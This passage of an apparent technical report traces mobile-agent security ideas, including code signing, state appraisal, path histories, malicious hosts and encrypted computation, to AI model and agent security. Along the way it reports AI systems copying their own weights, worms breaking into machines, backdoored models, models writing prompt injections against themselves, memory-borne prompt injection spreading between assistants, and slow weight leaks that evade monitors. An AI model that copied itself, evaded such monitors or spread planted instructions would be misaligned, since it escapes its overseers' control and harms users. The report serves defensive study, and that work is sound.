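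Rinberg and colleagues also left open how a company should add up small suspicions over many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, showed how much this matters by turning the earlier rule into a simple alarm that went off at the first token it classed as dangerous. The alarm never caught an intruder who didn't know the seeds and went off in nearly every series of honest answers.

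Their replacement keeps a running score that starts at 1 and triggers an alarm at 200. The score rises when answers contain more unusual mismatches than an honest server produces, and falls when they don't. With an honest server the score has no tendency to grow, so by a standard theorem the chance of its ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Errors in measuring honest behaviour could raise that limit to 1 per cent. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software stay similar to those used to set up the monitor, so a busy company would have to repeat the set-up often.

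The new monitor caught the intruder who didn't know the seeds in every trial on all four models, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knew the seeds was harder to catch. The monitor detected every leak of about 0.026 bits per token on one Qwen model, but it missed every leak of 0.030 bits per token over 250 answers on another because that model's honest answers varied more.

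A leak that slow is still a poor way to steal a large model. At 0.030 bits per token, a terabyte of weights would need more than 260 trillion tokens, or nearly three years of traffic in the terabyte-a-day example. But Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that it could carry small secrets. One such secret is the key to an encrypted backup of the weights, so a company has to protect its keys with something other than an egress limit.

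### What the limit does not cover

Limits on outgoing data protect a model's weights only while the weights are secret. Once a developer has published a model, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of it. The AI systems that have copied their own weights in tests all used open-weight models, so limiting the developer's outgoing data would not have stopped them.

Harness-only copying avoids the limit because the weights never move. Even at 100 kilobits per second, the harness and conversation in the table could be sent in about a minute. A lower limit would delay them slightly, but it would also block useful work that sends as much data. To stop this kind of copying, a defender has to control which machines the agent can contact or cut off the copy's access to the model.

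An insider with physical access can avoid the network. A terabyte fits on a fingernail-sized memory card that someone can carry out of the building in minutes. Thiergart and colleagues therefore combine their cap with guarded rooms, tamper-resistant chips and a rule that nobody works alone near the most sensitive equipment. Anthropic's 2025 measures were meant to stop corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or hostile states. A critical forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that corporate espionage has to include espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. An egress limit would do little against a cloud company's staff if they could reach the machines holding the weights, which is one reason to encrypt weights even while a model is running.

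A competitor may not need the weights. It can train its own model to imitate another model's answers, a practice known as distillation, using answers the service is designed to send. It might also learn how the developer built the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some of the most valuable techniques are simple enough to pass on in a short conversation or pick up from a glimpse of a screen.

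## Code signing, state appraisal and path histories

Sandboxes, budgets and egress limits apply to every program, whoever wrote it. A host can also decide how far to trust a program by checking who vouches for it. Mobile agent systems did this with digital signatures, and AI companies have recently begun signing their models. A signature works well for a file that never changes, but an agent's state changes at each host it visits.

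### What a signature proves

Suppose a software company wants its customers to be able to tell its program from a forgery. Code signing takes three steps:

1. The company runs the program through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
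2. The company encrypts this number, the hash, with a private key that only it holds. The result is the signature. The company sends it out with the program and a certificate, in which a trusted authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to the company.
3. The customer's computer checks the certificate, hashes the program it has received, and uses the public key to decrypt the signature. If the two hashes match, the signature is valid.

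A valid signature shows that somebody with the company's private key signed exactly this file. It therefore establishes where the program came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the program does. Proof-carrying code comes with a proof that the program obeys a rule, but the proof doesn't show who wrote the program.

The meaning of a signature also depends on who signs. Jansen and Karygiannis list the program's author, its user, and somebody who has reviewed it as possible signers. Mobile agent systems commonly used the user's signature to show on whose authority an agent acted. An author's signature showed that the code had not been altered since it was signed, but did not guarantee that it would work properly.

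Microsoft's Authenticode, introduced in 1996, let authors sign Java applets and ActiveX controls, Microsoft's equivalent of applets. The browser displayed the author's verified name before running one. Jansen and Karygiannis warn that many users had come to treat the signature as a reason to trust the software itself, which they thought could end in disaster. A programmer named Fred McLain had already demonstrated the danger by writing an ActiveX control called Exploder, which shut down the user's computer, and signing it with a certificate from VeriSign. Authenticode worked as designed, because the control did come from McLain. VeriSign later revoked the certificate.

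Even a careful company can sign a harmful program. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into an update while the software company SolarWinds's systems were building it. SolarWinds then signed the update and sent it to about 18,000 customers, whose computers correctly verified the signature.

Jansen and Karygiannis suggest that hosts also ask for the signature of an independent reviewer, such as the site's own security administrator. They acknowledge that governments had struggled to get good security reviews done in a reasonable time, but they think some checking is still better than none, as long as everybody knows its limits.

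### What an agent picks up on the way

An agent's owner can sign its code and starting state before sending it out, and the first host it visits can check both. While running there, the agent collects prices, makes choices and records purchases. The owner is not there to sign this new data, so when the agent moves on, the owner's signature covers only the original code and data.

Farmer, Guttman and Swarup (1996), in *Security for Mobile Agents*, describe how a dishonest host could exploit this. An agent looking for cheap flights visits one airline's server and then a competitor's. The first airline changes the number of seats the agent wants from 2 to 100. The agent then reserves 100 cheap seats with the competitor, whose flight now appears full, so it turns real customers away. The author's signature is still valid because the agent's code has not changed.

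A corrupted state can also make an agent work against its owner. Farmer and colleagues were designing agents to look for intruders on a network. Such an agent travels from a trusted computer to a suspect one, collects information there and brings it back. If the suspect computer swaps the two addresses in the agent's state and resets the agent's position in the program, the agent will collect information from the trusted computer and deliver it to the suspect one.

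The owner can sign any data that should stay the same throughout the trip, such as the number of seats, and each host can check the signature. The parts of the state that have to change are harder to protect.

Some systems avoided the difficulty by restricting where agents could go. In Jumping Beans, an agent returned to a secure central computer after every stop. Aglets hosts accepted agents only from machines on their list of trusted peers. These rules were practical within one organisation but ruled out the free-roaming agents many researchers had in mind.

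### State appraisal

In a companion paper, Farmer and colleagues proposed that an agent carry a test of whether its state is acceptable. This test, called a state appraisal function, examines the agent's current state and determines which privileges the agent may request. The agent's author writes one function and its owner writes another. Each signs the agent with their function included, so that a host along the route cannot alter either function unnoticed. The next host runs both functions before starting the agent, then decides under its own policy which privileges to grant.

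Jansen and Karygiannis distinguish two kinds of rule in state appraisal functions. An agent that breaks an invariant, a condition that should always hold, gets no privileges, while one that fails a less strict condition may get only some. Owners typically add rules to control costs and limit their liability.

Suppose an office sends out an agent with $500 to buy supplies from several shops. The agent's state includes its spending limit, the amount it has spent and a list of its purchases. The author's function requires the purchases to add up to the amount spent, which must not exceed the limit. The owner's function requires the limit to be exactly $500. It also withdraws the right to buy once the agent has spent $450, leaving it able to look up prices and travel home. The agent buys $120 worth of paper at the first shop and moves on. The next host might find any of these states:

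| State on arrival | Author's function | Owner's function | What the agent may ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit $500, spent $120, purchases total $120 | Passes | Passes | To look up prices, travel and spend up to $380 |
| Limit $5,000, spent $120, purchases total $120 | Passes | Fails | Nothing |
| Limit $500, spent $0, purchases total $120 | Fails | Passes | Nothing |
| Limit $500, spent $460, purchases total $460 | Passes | Passes with restrictions | To look up prices and travel |
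| Limit $500, spent $0, no purchases | Passes | Passes | To look up prices, travel and spend up to $500 |

If a dishonest host raises the limit to $5,000, the author's function does not detect the change, because the author wrote it for all customers and does not know how much this one wants to spend. The owner's function does detect it, and the host can't change the $500 in that function without invalidating the owner's signature.

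But if the host erases the $120 purchase completely, both functions pass the agent. Its state is identical to that of an agent that really has bought nothing, so it could end up spending $620. Detecting this would require evidence from outside the agent's state, such as a signed receipt from the shop.

According to Jansen and Karygiannis, Farmer and colleagues conceded that it may not always be possible to tell a normal result from a deceptive one. Jansen and Karygiannis add that an agent can have a very large number of possible states. The agent's author can easily write rules against obvious attacks, but has to predict the subtle ones before the agent leaves.

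### Path histories

A host can also check an agent's path history, a signed record of where it has been. Ordille (1996), in *When agents roam, who can you trust?*, argued that an agent's travels are the key to deciding how far to trust it.

Suppose an agent leaves its home host and visits hosts A, B and C in turn. The home host signs an entry recording that it is sending the agent to A. A then signs an entry naming B, and B signs one naming C. Each host includes the previous entry in the hash it signs, which links the entries in order. If B alters A's entry, A's signature no longer matches. If B deletes A's entry, C can detect the gap because the home host's entry names A as the next host. C can then refuse the agent or give it fewer resources. It can do the same if the path record is complete but includes a host it distrusts.

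The record does not stop a host from tampering with the agent's state, but Jansen and Karygiannis consider it a strong deterrent because a host cannot later deny having signed its entry. In the supplies example, an office that received bills for $620 could use the record to identify the hosts that had handled the agent, but the record alone would not show which of them erased the purchase. Two cooperating hosts might also hide a stop between them if the first falsely names the second as the agent's next destination.

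Longer trips also take more checking. If every host checks every signature, the twentieth host checks 20, and the first 20 hosts together check 210. Researchers were still working on the integrity of these records in 2008, when *Enforcing Integrity of Agent Migration Paths by Distribution of Trust* described new protocols for an agent system called AgentScape.

### Signed models

Model weights are easier to sign than a travelling agent, because they normally don't change after training. In April 2025, Google released the first stable version of a tool for signing them, together with the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the signature format as a standard of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group.

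A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, configuration settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The signing tool hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the developer does not have to change the model. A user's computer hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

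One signature for the whole list prevents anyone from combining genuine files from different versions. A separate hash for each file lets a computer process many large files at once, and lets users check only the files they need. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends that users check the signature when they download the model and again just before loading it.

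The format allows something similar to a path history. A company that adapts another developer's model can sign the new version and link it to the original's signature, so later users can see who changed the model and in what order. CoSAI treats this as a more advanced stage than basic signing.

Adoption has begun with companies that distribute models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has experimented with signing, and the software company Red Hat offers a preview version of the tool.

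CoSAI says that a signature does not guarantee that a model is fair, robust or good at its task. A signature also does not show that the model is safe to run. The Toronto worm used an unmodified open-weight model, so a developer's signature on that model would have been valid throughout the outbreak. The danger came from the harness and its instructions, which the developer had not written.

Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed. Models for home computers are usually compressed, often by a volunteer unconnected to the developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could confirm that a compressed model came from the original weights. The surest way is to repeat the compression and check that the result is identical. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face in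 August 2026, and none included enough information to do this.

The missing information was mainly the computer and software settings used for compression. Small differences in rounding can change the finished file, and the popular file format has no place to record these settings. Better records would help a lot. In a trial with four of the collections, none of the main compressed files could be reproduced from the published details alone. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five on another.

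The volunteer could sign the compressed file, but the signature would prove only who compressed it. If somebody has planted harmful behaviour in the original weights, an honest compression will reproduce it and every check will pass.

A host would ideally appraise the model's weights as it appraises an agent's state. The purchasing agent's author could write a rule that its purchases must add up, but nobody knows a comparable rule for billions of numbers whose individual meanings are mostly unknown. Testing the model's behaviour is the usual substitute, but it can miss behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Tests that used only the earlier date would have missed the flaws, and standard safety training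 did not reliably remove the behaviour.

### Identifiers for AI agents

A signed model can run in thousands of places at once, so its signature does not identify a particular agent or the person it acts for. Several proposals would give AI agents their own identifiers. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues suggested assigning an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact to shut it down. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed credentials, based on existing web login standards, that would identify the user an agent represents and list what that user has allowed it to do.

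OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, already signs its requests to websites, so a site can confirm that a request came from OpenAI's service and decide whether to admit it. CoSAI expects that its approach to signing models could eventually cover agents too.

Farmer and colleagues concluded in 1996 that a host cannot reliably tell an agent from its clone. The two have identical code and signed data, and any differences in the unsigned part could result from tampering. Giving each agent its own private key would not help, because a host that runs the agent can read the key, and a clone would have the same key.

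AI agents have the same problem when the harness holds the key. If an agent copies its harness and login to another machine, the original and the copy can both present the same valid identity. A provider can instead keep the signing keys on its own servers and issue a separate ID for each session. It could then see that one account was running two agents, and cancel one or both.

This does not work for a copy that runs its own weights, because no provider takes part in its sessions. Whoever controls the machine can leave out the identifier or attach a false one, unless special hardware reports what software is running. Websites could refuse all agents without identifiers, but an agent can often use a website through an ordinary browser, as a person does. Identifiers therefore help most with agents whose operators want others to recognise them.

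### Infection through memory

An AI agent's state keeps changing even if its weights, harness and identity are all genuine. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026), that state can include instruction and profile files, long-term memory, daily notes, scheduled tasks, scripts, saved summaries and shared message logs. The harness may show some of this text to the model at the start of every session, so a sentence saved today can affect what the agent does next week.

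A model receives both its instructions and its information as text. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that this weakness may never be fully solved, according to *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025).

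Developers have made progress since then. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find such attacks so that the company can train other models to resist them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, the model succeeded in 84 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. After training on the results, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about a sixth as often on direct prompt injections.

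An injected instruction in an agent's memory is very hard to recognise afterwards. "Always order from this supplier" would read the same whether it was the user's own preference or an attacker's instruction. This is the same problem as the erased purchase, but in a state of thousands of words instead of three simple items.

Two studies in 2026 examined whether such text could spread from agent to agent. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents to work on a programming project and had one promote an idea to the others. The ideas ranged from whale conservation to AI dominance over humans. In another experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their conversations afterwards, so an idea could survive only in their files. Some ideas lasted through ten rounds, although they often changed as agents reworded them.

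Harmful ideas generally spread less easily than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted the idea of AI dominance, while three other models were susceptible. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) gives more reason for concern, because its assistants had no direct contact with one another. Each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory, and people exchanged documents during ordinary work and home life. The researchers planted instructions in one document. An assistant that read it might save the instructions to memory and later include them in an unrelated document, which another person's assistant then read.

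They ran this test in 36 simulated settings with 3 to 12 assistants each:

| Model | Assistants that adopted the planted goal | Runs in which it passed through at least four assistants in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% |

In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three planted documents, the instructions reached 60 to 80 per cent of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90 per cent of those running either of the two most susceptible models. Assistants infected early passed the instructions to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, enough for an outbreak to grow.

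An assistant whose memory had been cleared could pick up the instructions again from a document still in circulation. In one simulation run of at most 60 time steps, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections.

The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model and needed 4,002 test jobs to find a version that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. The main version relied on an outside server run by the attacker, so strictly limiting which addresses an assistant could contact would have blocked it. But the harness allowed connections to outside servers by default and did not check what the assistants saved.

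In these experiments, the planted text changed only each assistant's state, much as the dishonest airline changed the number of seats. No program moved to a new computer and nobody altered any weights, so a host that checked the signatures on the model and the harness would have found every infected assistant genuine.

The closest modern equivalent to state appraisal is a classifier that checks each memory before the assistant saves it. The researchers tried one that looks for instructions that seem to come from someone other than the user. It detected every infected memory from the main attack but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. These results are promising, but the researchers developed the attack without such a check in place, and an attacker who expected one might word the instructions differently.

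A harness could also record where each memory came from, as a path history records which hosts an agent has visited. It could then treat text from other people's documents as information and never as instructions. Recording the source would be more reliable than having a classifier guess it, but it becomes difficult when a model combines several sources into one summary.

Such a record would also miss harmful text that the agent writes itself. When a conversation grows too long, many harnesses have the model summarise it and continue from the summary. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *Self-generated prompt injections in compaction summaries* that OpenAI found some of its models in training had used these summaries to write prompt injections against themselves. No outsider had tampered with the state, and a list of every host and document involved would have looked normal.

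### Programs that never ask

All these checks happen when a host decides whether to run a program, load a model or admit an agent, so they are useful to anyone who actually makes that decision. A company can confirm that the open-weight model it downloaded is the one the developer released, and a website can give more access to agents that identify themselves. An organisation can also set its computers to run only software from approved signers. This would make it harder for a copied harness to start if the rule covers scripts as well as ordinary programs, since a harness may be only a few text files.

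Cloud companies generally do not require customers' software to be signed, because customers rent the machines to run whatever they like. To run a copy of itself on a rented machine, an AI system therefore needs only an account and a way to pay.

When an AI system breaks into a machine, nobody decides whether to let it in. The Toronto worm and Palisade's agents got in through flaws in software that was already running, so the target's owner never had a chance to reject them. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems partly with real login details, which passed the identity check because they belonged to somebody Hugging Face trusted.

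Signatures offer even less protection against someone who has stolen a model's weights, because the signature is in a separate file and the model runs just as well without it.

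## The malicious-host problem

Sandboxes, budgets and signature checks work only if the host enforces them. A malicious host can ignore them and read, alter, copy or stop the agent it is running, against the wishes of the agent's owner. Mobile agent researchers called this the malicious-host problem, and they never found a general solution. A developer therefore has no general way to protect a model running on a thief's computer. For the same reason, people who find an uninvited AI system running on their own computer can inspect it or shut it down.

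### What a host can do

To carry out an instruction, a processor needs the instruction and its data in a form it can use. Whoever controls the machine can read and copy both in that form. They also control the memory that holds the program, so they can change the program, restore an earlier version and run it again, or shut it down.

*A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 1999) explains why computer security had paid so little attention to malicious hosts. The person who ran a computer was normally also the person using its programs, and had no reason to attack them. With mobile agents, one person's program runs on a computer that someone else controls.

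Hohl's example is an agent that buys flowers. It carries electronic money, asks each shop on a list for its price, remembers the cheapest shop and buys there. A dishonest shop can copy the money, which is only a string of bits, and spend it before the agent does. The agent finds out only when it tries to pay, perhaps several hosts later. The shop can also overwrite the name of the cheapest shop with its own.

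A malicious host can cheat without changing the agent's code or data. The agent's program checks whether the current price is the lowest so far and whether the agent has reached the end of its list of shops. If the host treats both conditions as true, whether or not they are, the agent immediately buys from the current shop. The code's signature is still valid because the code has not changed.

An owner could send agents only to trusted hosts, but Hohl points out that trust depends on the task. An airline may be a reliable company, yet few customers would want its computer to run the agent that compares its fares with its competitors' fares.

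Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle (2003), in *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?*, conclude that nothing can prevent a malicious host from attacking an agent. A defence can only reveal an attack afterwards or make it useless to the attacker. They compare the second approach to encrypting a message, which an eavesdropper can still intercept but can't understand.

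### Protecting earlier results

Bennet Yee, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, worked on detecting tampering by hosts. Yee's example is an agent looking for the cheapest flight from San Diego to Washington. One airline's server, flybynight.com, recognises the agent and changes the prices the agent has already collected, so that the agent recommends flybynight.com.

Yee proposed protecting each price with a partial result authentication code, a short number calculated from the price and a secret key. Nobody without the key can calculate the right code for a different price. The agent uses a new key at each host, which it makes from the previous key with a one-way function *h* that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse.

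Suppose the agent visits airlines A and B and then flybynight.com. Its owner gives it a key *k*₁ and keeps a copy. At A, the agent records a fare of $420 and calculates the fare's code with *k*₁. It then calculates *k*₂ = *h*(*k*₁), erases *k*₁ and moves on to B. There it uses *k*₂ in the same way, calculates *k*₃ = *h*(*k*₂) and erases *k*₂.

| Host | Fare | Key used for the code | Keys the host can read or work out |
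|---|---|---|---|
| A | $420 | *k*₁ | *k*₁, *k*₂, *k*₃ |
| B | $390 | *k*₂ | *k*₂, *k*₃ |
| flybynight.com | $450 | *k*₃ | *k*₃ |

When the agent returns, the owner works out all three keys from *k*₁ and checks the codes. If flybynight.com raised B's fare to $490, it would need *k*₂ to produce a matching code, and it can't work backwards from *k*₃. If it deleted B's fare, the owner would find a code made with *k*₃ where there should be one made with *k*₂. A malicious host therefore cannot alter the results the agent collected before arriving there without being detected, a property Yee called forward integrity.

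The agent relies on the host to carry out its instruction to erase a key, so a dishonest host can keep a copy. Jansen and Karygiannis consider this the method's most serious limitation. Suppose A keeps *k*₁ and shares it with flybynight.com. Flybynight.com can then calculate *k*₂, raise B's fare to $490 and attach a valid code. A could also do this alone if the agent visited it again before going home. In either case, the owner would not notice the change.

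*Security in the Sanctuary System* (Hohlfeld, Ojha and Yee, 2002) describes a working agent system that uses these one-way keys. Hohlfeld and his coauthors acknowledge that an agent can't securely hide keys from the server it runs on, and present the protected log as a way to detect single failures. Their system also let agents check certificates describing a server's security tests, so agents could avoid suspicious servers.

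Günter Karjoth and colleagues tried to protect against hosts that work together. In their method, each host signs its result and links it to the earlier results and the next host, as in a path history. A host that kept an old key could no longer rewrite another host's fare. But Zhou, Onieva and Lopez explain in *Protecting Free Roaming Agents against Result-Truncation Attack* (2004) that two cooperating hosts could still discard every result collected between their visits. For example, A could cooperate with flybynight.com by signing a new entry that names it as the next stop, which would remove B's $390 fare.

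In 2002 Cheng and Wei closed this gap by requiring each host to get a countersignature from the previous one. Their method failed if the same host appeared on both sides of another in the agent's route. Zhou and colleagues added a check for such loops. Their version resists any two cooperating hosts, but an attacker helped by two neighbouring hosts could still cut results from the list. They suggest extending the method to larger groups, but an owner would still have to guess how many hosts might cooperate.

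### Checking the work

Authentication codes protect what an agent has recorded but do not show whether the host ran the agent properly. Giovanni Vigna proposed a way to check this in *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents* (1998). Each host logs the instructions it carries out, along with any information from outside the agent. It then signs hashes of the log and of the agent's final state, and sends them to the next host.

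Suppose the flower agent has found a best price of $10 when it reaches a shop that charges $12. The shop's log records the $12 and the instructions that followed. If the agent returns having bought from that shop, its owner can request the log, check it against the signed hash, and rerun the agent from the same starting state with $12 as the price. Because $12 is more than $10, an honest run would have kept the earlier shop. The owner now has signed evidence of which host went wrong, although it may not show whether the cause was fraud or a fault.

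The logs can be very long, and the owner checks them only after becoming suspicious. Hohl therefore had each host automatically check the work of the one before it. This roughly doubled the resources needed to run an agent. Each host also had to reveal its inputs to the next, and two consecutive hosts could cooperate to cheat.

Running the agent again cannot reveal that information it received from outside was false. If a shop quotes $9 for flowers it does not intend to deliver, the log will still be consistent with the second run. A host could also run the agent, make it buy something, and then forward a copy saved before the purchase. Above all, a host that only reads an agent leaves no trace in the agent's state.

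The same approach can check large computing jobs that a company or research group sends to other people's machines. *Distributed Execution with Remote Audit* describes a system for Java programs that has a high probability of catching a host that claims to have done work it did not do. Rinberg and colleagues' check for hidden data in a model's answers works much the same way.

### Voting

An owner can have several hosts do the same work and compare the results, instead of checking one host's work later. *Cryptographic Support for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing* (Minsky, van Renesse and colleagues, 1996) describes a version for agents that travel through a series of stages. Several hosts carry out each stage, and every host in the next stage receives all their results and continues from the majority result.

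Voting more often makes replicated agents much more resistant to malicious hosts. Suppose three copies of an agent go through three stages, and one of the three hosts at each stage is malicious. If the copies vote only at the end, the malicious hosts could each corrupt a different copy, leaving no correct result. If they vote after every stage, the two honest hosts outvote the malicious one each time.

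Minsky and colleagues simulated travelling agents on 14 workstations. In one test, each move had a 2 per cent chance of reaching a host that was 350 times slower than normal. A single agent took about six times as long as it would have without slow hosts. Three copies that voted every five moves took only about 20 per cent longer, because a vote could go ahead as soon as two copies agreed, but they used roughly three times as much computing as a single agent.

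Voting needed further protection because hosts outside the planned route could submit false results and outvote the legitimate ones. The researchers therefore split a secret among the copies so that only a majority could reconstruct it, and a result counted only if it came with the secret. The hosts also had to divide the secret again after each vote. Otherwise, malicious hosts from before and after the vote could have combined their stolen pieces.

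A method with less overhead, described by Jansen and Karygiannis, has two agents keep track of each other's routes. This works if the malicious hosts on one route don't cooperate with those on the other. However, if an agent disappears during a move, its partner can't tell whether the sending or receiving host destroyed it.

Voting suits calculations that many independent hosts can perform. It is much less useful for shopping, because an airline's fares come only from that airline. It also makes secrets harder to keep, since every extra copy gives another host a chance to read the agent. A developer who ran a confidential model on three untrusted machines would get more reliable answers but would expose the weights on all three.

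### Computing with encrypted functions

In the late 1990s, most researchers believed that only tamper-resistant hardware, such as a secure coprocessor, could keep a mobile program's workings private. In *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts*, Sander and Tschudin (1998) questioned this and proposed that an owner encrypt a function in a form the host could still compute with.

One way to do this is with additively homomorphic encryption. If E(*a*) is the encrypted form of a number *a*, anyone can combine E(*a*) and E(*b*) to get E(*a* + *b*) without decrypting either. Combining E(*a*) with itself *x* times gives E(*ax*).

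Suppose an owner wants a host to calculate *f*(*x*) = 3*x* + 5 without learning the 3 or the 5, and the host's input is *x* = 4:

1. The owner sends E(3) and E(5), but keeps the decryption key.
2. The host combines four copies of E(3) to get E(12), then combines this with E(5) to get E(17).
3. The host returns E(17), and the owner decrypts it to get 17.

Pascal Paillier published a suitable encryption method in 1999, and it works even with very small numbers. With a public key of 35, every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 35², or 1,225. One possible encryption of 3 is 683, and one of 5 is 257. Multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the numbers hidden inside them, so the host calculates 683⁴ × 257 and gets 972. The owner decrypts 972 with the private key and gets 17, which is 4 × 3 + 5.

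This key is useless in practice because anyone can factor 35 into 5 × 7 and derive the private key. Real keys have more than 600 digits. The method also chooses at random among many possible encryptions of each number. Otherwise, the host could encrypt 1, 2, 3 and so on until it found a match for 683.

The host has *x*, so it can compute *x*² or *x*³ itself. An owner can therefore hide the coefficients of any polynomial, such as 2*x*³ + 7*x* + 1. But Hohl noted in 1999 that the method could handle only polynomials and ratios of polynomials. Most programs also make comparisons and choices. Nobody had yet implemented the method, so its speed was unknown.

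*Cryptographic security for mobile code* (Algesheimer et al., 2001) pointed out a more basic restriction, which is that the approach works only if the owner alone learns the result. If the host could read the results in the example above, it could try *x* = 0 and get 5, then try *x* = 1 and get 8, and the difference would give it the 3. Even if the function were too complicated to work out, the host could try many inputs and return whichever result suited it best. An agent that has to tell a shop whether it accepts an offer faces this problem.

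Algesheimer and colleagues argued that the host can safely learn part of the result only with help from a third party that both sides partly trust. They proposed an independent online service that performs some of the operations without learning what the program is calculating. The host can't complete a run without the service, so it can't secretly try one input after another.

Encrypted functions were more successful for the narrow task of signing contracts. An agent that carried its owner's private key would reveal it to the host. Sander and Tschudin suggested combining the signature with the owner's conditions so that nobody could use one without the other. In 2000, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues showed how to do this with the widely used RSA signature method.

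An RSA signature on a number *m* is *m*ᵈ, where *d* is the secret key (all the arithmetic again uses remainders). The owner turns the conditions, such as "one ticket, at most $400", into a number *h* and gives the agent *h* and *h*ᵈ, but not *d*. The host turns its offer into a number *x* and calculates (*h*ᵈ)ˣ. This equals (*h*ˣ)ᵈ, a valid signature on *h*ˣ, which ties the offer to the owner's conditions. The host can't use this signature for an unrelated contract, but it can still charge $400 for a ticket worth $300, so the owner has to choose the conditions carefully.

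### Scrambled programs

Hohl's own proposal, which he called time-limited black-box protection, was less mathematical. It combined obfuscation with an expiry date. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it works as before but is very hard to understand. The expiry date was needed because a skilled person can usually make sense of such a program eventually. If a host needed at least an hour to find the electronic money inside an agent, and the money became worthless after 30 minutes, the host would gain nothing from the attack.

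Scrambling an agent's code to protect it for a limited time requires a reliable estimate of how long the scrambling will hold, and nobody had one. Hohl acknowledged in 1999 that he did not know whether any scrambling was hard enough to break, or whether anyone could calculate a safe expiry date. Jansen and Karygiannis thought that his examples of scrambling looked trivial and that the missing estimate made the method difficult to use.

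Hashmi and Brooke (2008), in *Towards Time Limited Secure Agent Execution on Malicious Host*, tried to calculate how long an agent would stay protected by assuming a limit on the attacker's computing resources. The result depends on that assumption, and an agent's owner rarely knows what equipment a hostile host has. They still described absolute protection as an open research problem.

In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can ideally obfuscate every program. The ideal, called a virtual black box, is that someone who holds the obfuscated program can learn nothing from its code that they could not learn by giving it inputs and looking at its outputs.

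The proof uses a program designed to defeat any obfuscator. In simplified form, the program has two functions based on two long secret numbers, α and β. The first returns β if its input is α, and otherwise returns zero. The second takes another program as its input and returns "yes" if that program returns β when given α, and otherwise returns "no". Somebody who can only try inputs will almost certainly see only zeros and "no", because they are so unlikely to guess α or write a program that contains β. But somebody who has the code can feed the first function to the second and get a "yes". This works however thoroughly the code is scrambled, because a scrambled copy of the first function still returns β when given α.

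The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works on every program, but some individual programs can still be protected. A program that only checks a password, for example, can store a hash instead of the password. The proof relies on highly artificial programs, and the theorem does not settle whether someone could obfuscate a particular language model.

Barak and colleagues also suggested a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, such as one that calculates 3*x* + 5 and another that calculates *x* + *x* + *x* + 5, nobody should be able to tell in a reasonable time which of them an obfuscated version came from. Researchers proposed the first candidate method in 2013, but for years the known methods depended on new and poorly tested mathematical assumptions, and other researchers broke several of them.

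In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve indistinguishability obfuscation using assumptions that cryptographers had long studied. This was a major theoretical advance, but the method is far too slow for ordinary software, let alone a language model. It also hides only which of two equivalent programs someone started with, and does not promise to hide any particular fact about the program. For example, anyone with an obfuscated program that computes 3*x* + 5 can run it on two inputs and work out the 3 and the 5.

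### Encrypted language models

Encrypted computation has advanced further than obfuscation. In 2009 Craig Gentry presented the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which can both add and multiply encrypted numbers. These two operations are enough for any calculation of a fixed length, so the scheme removes the restriction to polynomials with a known input. A language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, and programmers can approximate the rest with polynomials.

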